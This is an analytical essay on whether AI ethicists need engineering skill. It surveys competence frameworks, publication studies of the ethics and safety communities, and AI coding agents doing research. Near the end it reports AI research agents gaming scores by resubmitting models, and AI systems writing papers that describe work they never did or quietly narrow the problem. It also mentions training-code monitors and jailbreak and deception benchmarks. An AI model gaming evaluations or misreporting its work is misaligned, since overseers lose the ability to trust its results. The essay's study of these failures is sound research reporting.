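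Ethicists need some technical understanding, and they need more at senior levels. At the lowest level, they must be able to explain clearly how simple technology and data products are built. Senior ethicists must be able to do the same for complex products and, with support, challenge the assumptions in a data science project. Lead ethicists must answer difficult questions about how complex products work and develop tools that turn ethical theory into practice. These tools could be software or checklists.

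Suppose a department wants a model to choose which benefit claims to check for fraud. A junior ethicist might explain to colleagues that the model was trained on past investigations. A senior ethicist might ask whether investigators used to concentrate on certain neighbourhoods, in which case the model could overestimate fraud there. Asking this valuable question takes technical knowledge rather than engineering skill. But if a bug makes the program count some couples' income twice, the ethicist will probably need an engineer to find it.

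The government evidently expects ethicists to depend on engineers in this way. The same framework has separate roles for data engineers, data analysts and analytics engineers. The only skills it lists for both ethicists and data engineers are problem management and communicating between technical and non-technical people. The definition doesn't show whether the ethicists now in government can program, or how many there are.

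### A European standard

In September 2025, a committee of CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, released a draft standard for the occupation for comment. CEN's *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2025) describes ethicists as primarily advisers rather than judges of what is right. Under the draft, an organisation's leaders make the final decisions, and moral deliberation is done by a committee, never by one ethicist alone. Ethicists should also have a contract that protects their independence.

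The draft sets out 11 competences, in two groups:

- Five concern governance: training colleagues, managing relations with interested parties, distinguishing ethical from legal concerns, communication, and managing resources.
- Six concern the life of an AI system: putting ethics into practice, assessing effects on society, auditing, documentation, ethical reasoning, and mediation.

The requirements for training others include knowing how adults learn and being able to design a curriculum. Managing relations with interested parties takes negotiation and conflict resolution. Auditing is the competence most likely to involve engineering, since even an audit as simple as *Gender Shades* took some programming. Ethicists should also keep up with AI research and technology.

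The committee deliberately set no levels of proficiency, so two people could both meet the standard with very different technical ability. It intended the standard as the basis for a certification scheme. Candidates would demonstrate knowledge through qualifications and experience, and skills by showing they can carry out "managerial or technical tasks". A certificate might therefore be weak evidence that its holder can write software.

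The standard has now been published as EN 18274:2026. The German standards institute lists a final draft from April 2026 (DIN's *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2026)), and the Estonian standards body lists the finished version as valid since 17 August 2026 (EVS's *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2026)). The committee could have changed details after the 2025 draft, but the British standards body's summary of the final text is almost the same as the draft's (BSI 2026). EVS lists no EU directive or regulation connected with the standard, and the draft let organisations decide what their ethicists do.

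### Reading code without writing it

Cocchiaro, Morley and colleagues had already tried to work out what an AI ethicist should know. Their paper, *Who is an AI Ethicist?*, first appeared as a preprint in July 2024 and compares AI ethicists with the ethics consultants who advise hospitals. According to a blog post that reproduces the abstract, Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care's *Who is an AI Ethicist* (2024), they also want ethicists to be free of conflicts of interest and able to criticise their employers.

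The comparison with hospitals supports using an adviser who doesn't code. A consultant who helps a family decide whether to continue treatment has to understand what the treatment involves and how likely it is to work, but doesn't have to perform it and can rely on doctors for the medical facts. An AI ethicist likewise relies on engineers for facts about a system, but those engineers may be under pressure to release it. An ethicist who can't check what they say is in a weaker position, even if her contract makes her independent.

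Cocchiaro and colleagues ask for a little more technical ability than the British government does. They looked at how many people in Europe call themselves AI ethicists on LinkedIn, and used job advertisements to identify the role's main duties and skills. Clark (2024), in *Good discussion paper on the Role and Expertise of AI Ethicists*, reproduces their ten areas of knowledge. Nine cover subjects such as moral theory, law, teaching and how companies work. The tenth is AI systems, including language models, statistical measures of fairness and enough technical awareness to read code, though not to write it.

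Requiring only the ability to read code is a sensible middle position, although people usually learn to read it by writing some. Someone who has never written a program may follow a short script but would struggle with a large system's code.

Clark thinks that many people who call themselves AI ethicists fall well short of these requirements. In Clark's view, some don't know what machine learning is or understand the statistics of bias, and few know moral theory deeply. Clark offers only personal experience as evidence and complains about "activists" in the field, so this illustrates the accusation well but does little to support it. Clark fairly criticizes the study because advertisements miss people who appoint themselves or whose employers give them the role without a proper selection process.

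The study and the European standard are not independent. Panai, one of Cocchiaro's co-authors, worked on the standard, according to his profile (*Enrico Panai*) from StandICT.eu, a programme that supports European experts in standards work. StandICT.eu also lists a project by Alessio Tartaro, another co-author, to bring the standard to working draft. The fact that both describe an adviser is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be from independent sources.

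### Builders and advisers

The advertisements and the definitions differ mainly because they cover different people. Wiese and colleagues began with AI jobs and kept those that mentioned ethics, so most of the jobs they found were for people who build or manage systems and have some ethical duties. The British government and the European committee began with the title "ethicist" and described someone who advises the builders. This difference is close to Ratti's distinction between building ethical commitments into a system and working out what they should be.

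The share of AI ethics jobs that require engineering skill depends on how the jobs are identified. For example, a bank might advertise 30 jobs for a new system that approves loans, one for an ethicist and 29 for engineers and data scientists. If nine of the 29 advertisements mention fairness or privacy, a keyword search would find ten AI ethics jobs, 90% of which require programming. A search for the title "ethicist" would find one job, which requires no programming.

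Neither the British government role nor the European draft is mainly about researchers. Junior ethicists in the British government help to summarise other people's research, and taking part in research is only one of the ten example tasks in the European draft. The closest evidence comes from the 38 research jobs in Rismani and Moon's sample. Employers generally expected even researchers in law, philosophy and social science to program a little. But these were industry jobs, and the sample excluded universities.

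An adviser who can't code may also have little influence. In *The State of Responsible, Ethical, and Public Interest Tech Jobs*, Donig reviewed 847 advertisements for work on AI ethics, responsible AI and AI safety, and thinks technical ethicists who can't read and write code will have little say in how systems are built. Donig also warns applicants about "ethics theater", meaning jobs with impressive titles whose holders write guidelines that engineers can ignore. One warning sign is an advertisement that mentions no technical skills.

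Donig doesn't report how many of the 847 jobs were of this kind, or follow anyone who took one. Most of Donig's signs of a serious employer have nothing to do with coding. They include a budget, regular work alongside engineers, and the authority to stop a profitable product that could do harm. An ethicist with that authority could ask an engineer to check the code. Without it, even an excellent programmer who found a fault might be unable to stop the release.

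## What publication records show about the two communities

Rismani and Moon left universities out of their sample of jobs, but many AI ethics researchers are academics. Their publication records are public and show what each paper is about, who wrote it and what else those people have written. Several groups of researchers have used such records to study AI ethics, AI safety or both. None of these groups tested whether the people they studied could build software, so their figures measure engineering skill only indirectly, and usually imprecisely.

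### The disciplines behind FAccT papers

For *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), Laufer, Jain and colleagues collected the 224 papers and extended abstracts that the FAccT conference published from 2018 to 2021. Two team members read each one and gave it every label that fitted. They put 61.3% under science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 29.7% under humanities, social science or arts. They labelled 11.3% as philosophy and 9.9% as law.

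These labels describe papers, not authors, and a scientific paper need not involve software. Laufer and colleagues looked for scientific contributions ranging from software libraries to mathematical analysis, so a proof that two measures of fairness conflict would count in the same way as a working tool for auditing a bank's model.

The data that FAccT researchers used suggest that some of the programming was modest. *WEIRD FAccTs* (Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 416 FAccT papers from 2018 to 2022 and found that 226 of them (54%) used a dataset. The share would be higher among full papers alone, because the 416 include abstracts and tutorials. Interviews and surveys counted as datasets, so even some of the 226 may have needed little code. Of the 75 papers that relied on a ready-made dataset, about one in nine used German Credit, which covers 1,000 people, few enough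 for an ordinary spreadsheet.

Laufer and colleagues also surveyed researchers by emailing 918 authors, reviewers and organisers, of whom 60 (6.5%) replied. Of these, 44 (75%) claimed expertise in science or engineering and 23 (39%) in the humanities, social sciences or arts. The percentages imply that 59 people answered this question, so at least eight claimed both.

The survey drew so few replies that it is weak evidence about the other 858 people. Those who answered may have had unusually strong feelings about the conference, and someone with expertise in "science" may be a statistician who rarely writes software. Still, technical subjects lead by about two to one in the counts of both papers and people, which makes it less likely that either count is badly wrong.

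The respondents disagreed about whether the conference was too technical. One blamed its weak links with philosophers on "the technical nature of FAccT scholarship". Another had heard people speak "with true disdain towards engineers", as though this were normal. Both may be right, since a conference can publish mostly technical work and still have attendees who resent it.

The balance may have shifted since 2021. Laufer and colleagues used software to group papers by vocabulary and found that legal, social-science and ethical topics became more common over the four years. However, a more recent review of a narrower subject, *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025), examined 43 papers from FAccT and its sister conference AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society) and concluded that researchers often favoured technical precision over social questions. Yet 34 of the 43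 papers did not explicitly check their measures or methods.

### Computer scientists working without social scientists

FAccT is a single conference, and anyone who submits a paper there has chosen to publish alongside computer scientists. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko, 2025) covers a much larger sample of 101,919 papers from arXiv, a public archive where researchers often post work before peer review. The papers date from 2014 to 2024 and come from the archive's sections on artificial intelligence, computer vision, language processing, and computers and society.

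Markus and colleagues did not know what the authors had studied, so they inferred each person's discipline from earlier publications:

1. They looked up the author's publications in Semantic Scholar, a database that assigns every paper a field of study.
2. They sorted those fields into three groups: computer science and engineering, natural sciences and medicine, and social sciences and humanities.
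3. If at least 90% of an author's papers fell into one group, the author got that label alone. Everyone else got two labels, for their two most common groups.
4. A team counted as purely computer science only if every member had that label and no other.

Suppose four computer scientists write a paper together, and one of them has previously published 17 papers in computer science and three in medical journals. Because only 85% of that person's papers are in computer science, they get two labels and the whole team counts as interdisciplinary. The rule can overstate how interdisciplinary a team is in this way, but it can also understate it. A philosopher with two papers in philosophy journals and 20 at conferences such as FAccT would count as a computer scientist if the database files those conferences under computer science, as it may well do. Markus and colleagues acknowledge that this could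 happen to people who do social science with computational tools.

To measure how much the papers dealt with society, the team trained a program on about 1,000 hand-labelled sentences. The program then searched abstracts, introductions and conclusions for ethical values such as fairness, privacy and safety, or public issues such as health and climate change. The standard was low enough that even using political tweets as data counted, so a paper on reading medical scans could score highly, although few people would call it AI ethics.

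Teams that included social scientists or humanists, but no natural scientists, devoted the largest share of their sentences to society. On average, 20.9% of their sentences were socially oriented, compared with 7.8% for teams of computer scientists alone. But computer scientists wrote far more papers. Their share of all socially oriented sentences rose from 49.0% in 2014 to 71.2% in 2024, while the share from the teams with social scientists or humanists fell from 25.7% to 3.8%.

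The paper contradicts itself about how common each type of team is. In the text, interdisciplinary teams make up a stable 75% or so of the sample, but in a caption, teams of computer scientists are the majority every year. The caption must be right. Papers written only by computer scientists averaged 7.8% socially oriented sentences, while those by every other type of team averaged at least 12.5%. If computer scientists wrote only a quarter of the papers, they would have supplied no more than about 17% of all the socially oriented sentences. If they wrote three-quarters, they would have supplied between 53% and 65%, which fits the published trend much better.

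Computer scientists probably wrote about 75% of the papers throughout the decade. In 2014 their share of the writing about society was two-thirds as large as their share of papers, and by 2024 the two shares were almost equal. Markus and colleagues suggest that norms within computer science may have changed, for example because conferences began asking authors for statements about social impact. They also mention a general move from basic methods towards applications.

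Another possible reason is that social scientists published elsewhere, perhaps in journals in their own disciplines. Teams that included them wrote a shrinking share of the papers, and the overall share of writing about society showed no clear trend. Some social scientists may instead have published so much on AI that the 90% rule now counts them as computer scientists.

The exact percentages are less reliable than the direction of the trend. The program that extracted the text failed to find an abstract in 86% of the papers. Markus and colleagues also report that 26% of all sentences concerned society, which is hard to reconcile with their averages for each type of team, which range from 8% to 21%. Even so, the trend is large, and it is inconsistent with the idea that AI ethics is a subject for people who know nothing about computing.

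### Who writes with whom

Markus and colleagues counted safety and fairness together, as parts of the same concern for society, but Roytburg and Miller separated them. They narrowed 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 to 6,442, using keywords and a language model. Of those, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, 2,874 only safety keywords, and 609 both.

FAccT and AIES, the two conferences devoted to ethics, supplied 1,349 of the 6,442 papers, so at least 1,610 of the purely ethics papers (54%) must have come from conferences on machine learning, language processing or computer security. Reviewers at those conferences usually expect experiments or mathematics. But ten of the twelve conferences that Roytburg and Miller chose were in these fields, so the sample was bound to contain many technical papers.

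Roytburg and Miller then drew a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers in the sample, with a tie between any two people who had written together. They found that 83.1% of the ties stayed within one community. For example, suppose there were 100 ties:

| The two co-authors | Ties |
|---|---|
| Both in safety | 47 |
| Both in ethics | 36 |
| One in each | 17 |

Of 100 co-authorship ties, 83 are within one community. Of the 64 that involve a safety researcher, 47 (73%) connect two safety researchers. Of the 53 that involve an ethics researcher, 36 (68%) connect two ethics researchers. These percentages match the 73.5% and 68.2% that Roytburg and Miller published. If the same people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, only about 51 ties would have been within one community.

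However, the way Roytburg and Miller labelled authors exaggerates the separation. An author's label comes from the keywords in their papers, so two people who have only ever written together will always get the same label, whatever they think of the other field. To rule out chance, Roytburg and Miller compared the real network with copies in which they had shuffled the labels. But shuffling also removes this automatic agreement between co-authors, so the comparison can't distinguish it from a real preference for one's own field.

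Roytburg and Miller also don't explain how they handled the 51% of authors whose papers contained keywords from both fields. Every tie between the communities must involve at least one of these people, because someone who has written only pure safety papers can't have co-written one with someone who has written only pure ethics papers. Roytburg and Miller presumably assigned each mixed author to the field that author leaned towards. If so, many of the 83 ties within a community may also involve people who work on both subjects.

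Other measurements in the same study suggest a narrower gap. Roytburg and Miller counted how many pairs of authors they could link in five steps from co-author to co-author. They could link 23.6% of pairs within safety, 15.0% within ethics, and 16.9% of pairs with one person in each field, so an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be linked to a randomly chosen safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. The figure for mixed pairs was still below the 21.5% they would have expected if the field labels made no difference. With seven steps, however, the gap between mixed pairs and pairs within a field was no longer statistically significant.

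Much of the connection between the two fields runs through a few people. The 1% of authors with the most co-authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the fields. But the figure was still 52.9% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels, so most of this concentration comes from the shape of the co-authorship network, in which a few people have very many co-authors.

The separation matters for engineering skill because people learn from those they work with. An ethics group without an engineer is less likely to find one through a safety researcher it already knows. But the data contain no evidence that only one community can program. Both publish at the same machine-learning conferences, and an ethics researcher who writes only with other ethics researchers may well have several engineers as co-authors.

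### Differences in topic and method

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared what the two fields study. Their 1,775 ethics papers include everything published at FAccT and AIES from 2018 to mid-2025. Their 1,780 safety papers come from an earlier collection, 35 organisations and some individual researchers. One of the two read the titles and abstracts and labelled each paper with up to three approaches to reducing risk, using a separate list for each field.

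The table groups these approaches and gives each group's share of all the marks on its field's list, calculated from the published counts.

| Approaches in AI ethics | Share | Approaches in AI safety | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness and inclusive design | 40% | Making models robust | 25% |
| Governance and accountability | 17% | Monitoring and evaluation | 15% |
| How people use AI | 11% | Interpreting models' internal workings | 14% |
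| Transparency and explanation | 11% | Teaching models what people want | 12% |
| Moral reasoning | 8% | Forecasting and studies of the field | 10% |
| Data governance and privacy | 6% | Theory | 9% |
| Social and environmental studies | 4% | Safe deployment | 8% |
| Reliable information | 3% | Limits on models' behaviour | 7% |
| Making models robust | 1% | | |

Judging by these topics, safety papers probably involve more machine-learning engineering. One of the most common safety approaches, with 217 marks, was getting models to cope with data unlike anything in their training. Another 131 marks were for adversarial training, in which researchers train a model on inputs designed to fool it. Such methods are hard to test without training and running models.

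Ethics papers more often called for other skills. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh gave 290 marks for designing systems with the people they affect, an approach almost absent from safety, and 169 for work on laws and regulation. But they gave 370 for measures of fairness, which require statistics and often some programming. Ethics researchers have also borrowed methods from safety, with 78 marks for applied interpretability research.

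Some safety research also needs no code. Theory includes 145 marks for mathematical foundations and 74 for decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. The share of such work is probably higher, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not collect posts from forums such as LessWrong, where safety researchers publish a good deal of conceptual work. Their sample also includes organisations that can afford large experiments, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

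A paper's topic is only a rough guide to the engineering behind it. The most common approach in ethics, with 453 marks, is studying the sources of bias, which could involve retraining a model 50 times or interviewing ten hiring managers. Another reader might also have sorted some papers differently, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not check their marks against an independent judgement.

### Fields that rarely discuss each other

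Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also measured how directly papers in each field dealt with the other field's ideas. They used a language model to score the full texts and classed 95.4% of papers as disengaged, meaning they neither discussed the other field's positions in any depth nor combined the two fields' concerns. About 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never referred to the other field.

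They checked the model's scores for 272 papers by hand. Their agreement with the model, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was at first only 0.48 for how much a paper engaged with the other field and 0.38 for how well it combined the two. They then read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, which raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62. This is a reasonable way to settle on a classification, but the higher figures don't independently test the model. The exact share of disengaged papers is therefore uncertain, although the 95% estimate would need to contain a great many errors for the true share to be below half.

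Papers that don't engage with the other field are usually on topics that don't call for it. For example, a researcher trying to make a face-recognition system more accurate on dark photographs has no particular reason to discuss the risk of losing control of AI. Only 32 papers rejected the other field's approach outright. Most were in ethics, where they made up 1.48% of papers, compared with 0.34% in safety.

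Another 59 papers tried to connect the two fields, mostly through questions about values. About 31% dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged papers. None dealt with making models robust, while 20% of the disengaged papers did. A typical joint question is whose values a model should learn. An ethicist can contribute a lot to that question without engineering skill, while a safety researcher supplies the training method. This division of labour is sensible, but it gives the ethicist little practice in building anything.

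### Journals and degrees

It is wrong to describe the AI ethics researchers in these samples as "non-technical," which is one version of the claim that they lack technical skill. At FAccT, technical papers outnumber those in the humanities and social sciences by about two to one, and on arXiv most writing about AI and society comes from people who publish almost entirely in computer science.

It may be more accurate for researchers who publish elsewhere. Roytburg and Miller covered only conferences, and Markus and colleagues chose arXiv because it attracts the people who develop AI. Legal scholars, philosophers and sociologists often publish in journals instead. Laufer and colleagues suspect this is one reason their respondents rated philosophy at FAccT low on merit and impact.

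These studies did not count journal papers, so the real proportion of AI ethics papers by technical authors is unknown. Including journals could change the overall picture. Suppose researchers publish 1,000 papers on AI ethics in a year, 600 at conferences and 400 in journals. If technical authors write 70% of the conference papers and 10% of the journal papers, they write 460 in all, or 46%. Someone who looked only at conferences would conclude that engineers dominate the field, or that it had hardly any if they read only law and philosophy journals.

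A publication record in computer science also doesn't measure engineering skill. A professor may have her name on 200 experimental papers without having debugged a program since her doctorate, because her students do the debugging.

There is less evidence on safety researchers' training. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list the mix of disciplines in both fields as an open question. The MATS figures on its early alumni give the level of their degrees but not the subject, and a doctorate in mathematics is very different preparation from one in robotics.

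Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have released their list of 3,555 papers, so someone could easily make a rough comparison by applying the 90% rule to authors in both fields. If 80% of safety authors and 65% of ethics authors published almost entirely in computer science, the difference in background would be real but modest. The comparison would still not measure which of them could build software.

To find out which authors had engineering skill, a researcher would have to ask about particular papers. They could draw 200 at random from each field, including journal articles and forum posts, and ask every author what they did and whether they could have repaired the code if it had broken. Authors might overstate their own skill, so the researcher could also ask their co-authors about them. The answers would show how often one person wrote all the software for a team.

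## AI agents that write the code for experiments

By late 2026, a coding agent may have written most of a paper's software, so asking co-authors which of them wrote it may be misleading. If agents can also run the experiments, a researcher who can't program may no longer be at much of a disadvantage. Much of the evidence comes from companies that sell coding agents and use them heavily themselves.

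### Ten faults in small models

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten faults in language models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. An agent had to find a training method that reduced the fault without making the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. Two of the three researchers worked at Anthropic, one as a fellow.

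Each fault had three to five benchmarks. On each one, the score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the new training closed:

(new result − old result) / (1 − old result).

A model that went from 60% to 80% had closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which falls sharply if a method does poorly on any one benchmark. Closing half the gap on each of three benchmarks gives 0.5. Closing the whole gap on two and none of it on the third gives 0, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.67.

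Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent did the following:

1. It read a survey of published methods, which other agents had compiled, and the results so far.
2. It chose a method and described it in a short paper, before there were any results to explain away.
3. It wrote the training code, which a monitoring model checked for forbidden shortcuts such as training on the benchmark's own questions.
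4. It trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
5. It sent the trained model to a separate program for scoring, and the result went to a forum that the other four agents could read.

For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a further benchmark that the agents had never seen.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, covering seven of the faults. The researchers averaged 2.5 years in technical AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment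 failures*.

The contest favoured the agents. They tried roughly 150 methods per fault and saw a score each time, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. The best of 150 scores is also partly due to luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and chance varied their scores with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top one would score about 8 points above its true level. Luck on that scale might explain a narrow win, but it could not explain a difference of 65 points.

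The study did not compare the agents' programming with the researchers'. Chen and colleagues implemented the human ideas themselves, so a researcher could take part without writing any code. They also tested whether the researchers' taste was useful as a starting point, by giving 30 new runs a human idea and letting another 30 choose their own. The two groups did about equally well. The agents in both groups had read the same published research, nearly all of it presumably by people, so the experiment tested only the value of one more human idea.

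People still did demanding engineering. They had to choose and check the benchmarks, build the scoring program, and keep the hidden test data out of the agents' reach. A mistake in any of these could have made all the results worthless. The team flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 of those cases, an agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance.

The agents worked on small models, with about 2 to 7 billion parameters, but the methods carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In an early test on a much stronger system, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on this data raised the unfinished model's score on an alignment audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

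A more serious limit is that every fault already had a benchmark. Agents can't improve a score that nobody knows how to measure, and some dangerous faults may have gone unnoticed. Others may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days, which would leave time for far fewer than 150 attempts.

### Everyday research at AI companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that in ordinary research, agents finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

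Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from a change in what researchers asked the agents to do. A researcher who learns what agents are bad at will stop giving them that work, and the success rate will rise even if the agents stay the same. But the researchers do value the agents. When they were asked what they would give up to keep them for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's staff.

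An agent that succeeds on 46% of tasks is much less useful to someone who can't tell which ones it did properly. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that apparently finished work could contain mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct. The agents also had trouble with software quality, so part of the advantage people at OpenAI still have over them is in engineering.

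Agents look more capable on tests with clear answers. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's benchmark greatly overestimate what agents can do in real research. According to Naam, the length of task that OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than those forecasts implied.

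However, the benchmark and OpenAI's figures measure different things. METR's tasks come with a way to check the answer, while a researcher at OpenAI may hand an agent a vague request involving a large private codebase. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

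METR spent 11 weeks studying how Anthropic uses AI in its research. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was assisting human researchers, who remained in control (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR also saw signs that AI working entirely by itself would soon contribute more.

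### Can models judge safety proposals?

If agents write the code, people may still be needed to decide which experiments are worth running. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could make that judgment too. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for safety research, which experienced researchers scored from 1 to 5. Pairs of researchers then discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and about which the researchers were strongly confident. A model got a pair right if it chose the proposal the researchers preferred.

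The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would have agreed on 77%. With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best result might have been luck.

Newer models have not clearly done better. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that when a shortcut is removed from the test, scores fall from older models to newer ones, especially among OpenAI's models, and drop below chance. A model that reliably scored below chance would be detecting a real difference between the proposals but choosing the ones the researchers disliked. Mowshowitz suggests that this could be a disagreement about how to do research, in which case the model would not necessarily be wrong.

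The researchers did not agree much with each other either. Before they discussed the proposals, their estimated agreement was 53%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, it was 68% among those who felt strongly confident, and it reached 77% only when Baig and colleagues excluded the close calls. A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that the judges had too few resources to form a considered opinion. People seem to be better than models at telling a good proposal from a clearly worse one, but the test is weak evidence that they can rank two decent ones.

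### Is judgement now scarcer than coding?

Infobae reports that OpenAI researchers working on safety monitoring and the later stages of training credited people with every main idea they named for two recent models. Researchers on the first stage of training said they had developed some ideas for the newer model in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

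Judgement mattered little in the study by Chen and colleagues because attempts were easy to make and a program scored them. Suppose that one idea in 50 works. Someone who can try 150 ideas has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, but someone who can try only three has a 6% chance. If better judgement raises the success rate to one idea in five, three attempts give a 49% chance. Judgement therefore matters much more when each experiment takes a month, or when people have to argue about whether it worked.

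AI models may find it easier to choose a research topic than to work out a good approach to it. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals written by six models with what researchers published in 2026. The models had read the literature of four research areas up to 2025. They chose much the same tasks and methods as the researchers, but rarely the same concrete approaches. Comparing proposals with published work could penalise a good idea that nobody else had. However, when experts reviewed the proposals without knowing who had written them, they rated those unlike any human paper lowest, and the models trailed people most in how likely the work was to succeed.

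Taste and engineering skill are not entirely separate, since knowing whether an approach will work may depend partly on having built similar things. Models also aren't uniformly better at engineering decisions than at research ones. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested 14 models on two types of choice that come up during long tasks. They averaged about 51% on both types in research, but 58% on one and 36% on the other in engineering.

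### The case that agents lower the barrier

Suppose a sociologist suspects that a hiring tool marks down people who have taken time off to care for a relative. She can write 200 pairs of applications that differ only in whether the applicant took such leave, and an agent can write the script that submits them and compares the scores. A current agent could probably write the software for an audit like *Gender Shades* easily. On this view, philosophers and social scientists can now do work that used to require an engineer, and their knowledge of the problem is what matters.

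There is some evidence that AI agents can do engineering work for researchers. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) reports that two coding agents, given the original data and code from published research, both reproduced a large share of the findings. In the podcast *Can AI 'vibe research' replace social science?* (Grossmann, 2026), Andy Hall describes extending one of his own papers with AI in an hour. In Brookings' *The train has left the station*, social scientists describe having agents turn a bare-bones version of a statistical method into fully functional software. Anthropic's decision to hire only legal scholars for a team that was originally going to include engineers is also consistent with this.

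Most of these people knew a lot before they started. Hall had written the paper he extended, so he was well placed to notice an odd result. None of these examples shows that someone who has never analysed data can now do it reliably.

The largest survey has the same limitation. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (Lyttelton, Massenkoff and Wilmers, 2026) surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026. 81% had used AI in their research, but only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. Among those who did, 97% used AI to write code for analysing data. Agents were most common among economists (39%) and political scientists (25%), and rare in public health (6%), communication (6%) and education (4%). People with typically male names used them at more than twice the rate of people with typically female names, even within the same discipline and career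 stage.

Coding agents seem to have generally spread faster in fields where programming is more common, perhaps because people who already write code hear about such tools first and can see what to do with them. One might expect the opposite if agents mainly helped people who couldn't program. The survey took place only a few months after coding agents became widely talked about, so this may have changed since.

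Users of coding agents posted about 75% more working papers over six months than others in the same discipline and at the same career stage, but they did not submit more papers to journals. Lyttelton and colleagues warn that the early users may have been more productive to begin with. They are also running an experiment that gives randomly chosen researchers access to Claude Code. This should show whether agents increase output, though its participants are also quantitative researchers.

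### The case that faulty code makes engineers more valuable

The opposing view is that agents move the difficulty from writing code to noticing when it is wrong. Galiani, López and Sosa (2026), in *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, gave six models 40 statistical programming tasks. The models succeeded 84% of the time when they could only write a script, and 97% of the time when they could also run and revise it. Running and revising the script eliminated almost all failures in which it crashed or left out a result, but only about half of those in which it ran normally and returned a wrong number.

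A 97% success rate is better than many people would achieve, but most of the failures are silent, and a research project contains many analyses. If each of 50 analyses has a 2% chance of a silent error, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 64%.

Such an error could happen when a philosopher tests whether a new way of training a model makes it less willing to help with scams. Her agent writes a script that sends 1,000 requests for such help to each of the old and new models. Another model grades each reply 1 for helping or 0 for refusing. The old model gets 300 ones, so it helps 30% of the time.

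The new model writes longer replies, and on 200 of them the grading model runs out of time. The agent wrote the script to record a 0 whenever grading fails, so that the script wouldn't crash. Of the 800 replies that get a grade, 240 get a 1, which is again 30%. But the script divides 240 by 1,000 and reports that the new model helps only 24% of the time.

The philosopher sees a complete table and a believable improvement. She wouldn't catch the error with a significance test, because if the two models were equally willing to help, luck would produce a difference this large only about once in 400 times. A programmer who read the script would probably suspect the line that turns failures into zeros. Leaving out the 200 ungraded replies would not fully fix the problem, since long replies may be more helpful to a scammer than short ones. Depending on what the ungraded replies contain, the true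 figure could be anywhere from 24% to 44%, so someone has to grade them.

She could also catch the error without reading any code. If the ungraded replies are like the rest, about 60 of the 760 zeros belong to replies that did help with a scam. If she read 20 of the zeros at random, she would have about an 80% chance of finding at least one of these. She could also ask how many replies had received a grade. But she has to think of asking, and people who have debugged scripts like this one are more likely to know that failures often end up as zeros.

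Agents can also misreport their experiments. Inc. Russia reports on a test at Carnegie Mellon University in which nine AI systems wrote 135 papers on open problems in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. About 114 failed a scientific integrity check, mostly because they described work the systems had not done. Some gave figures that did not match the systems' own logs, and in 21 cases a system had narrowed the problem without saying so. GPT-6 Astra, one of the nine systems, did the checking, and human scientists agreed with its judgements of quality only about two-thirds of the time, so the exact number of failures is uncertain.

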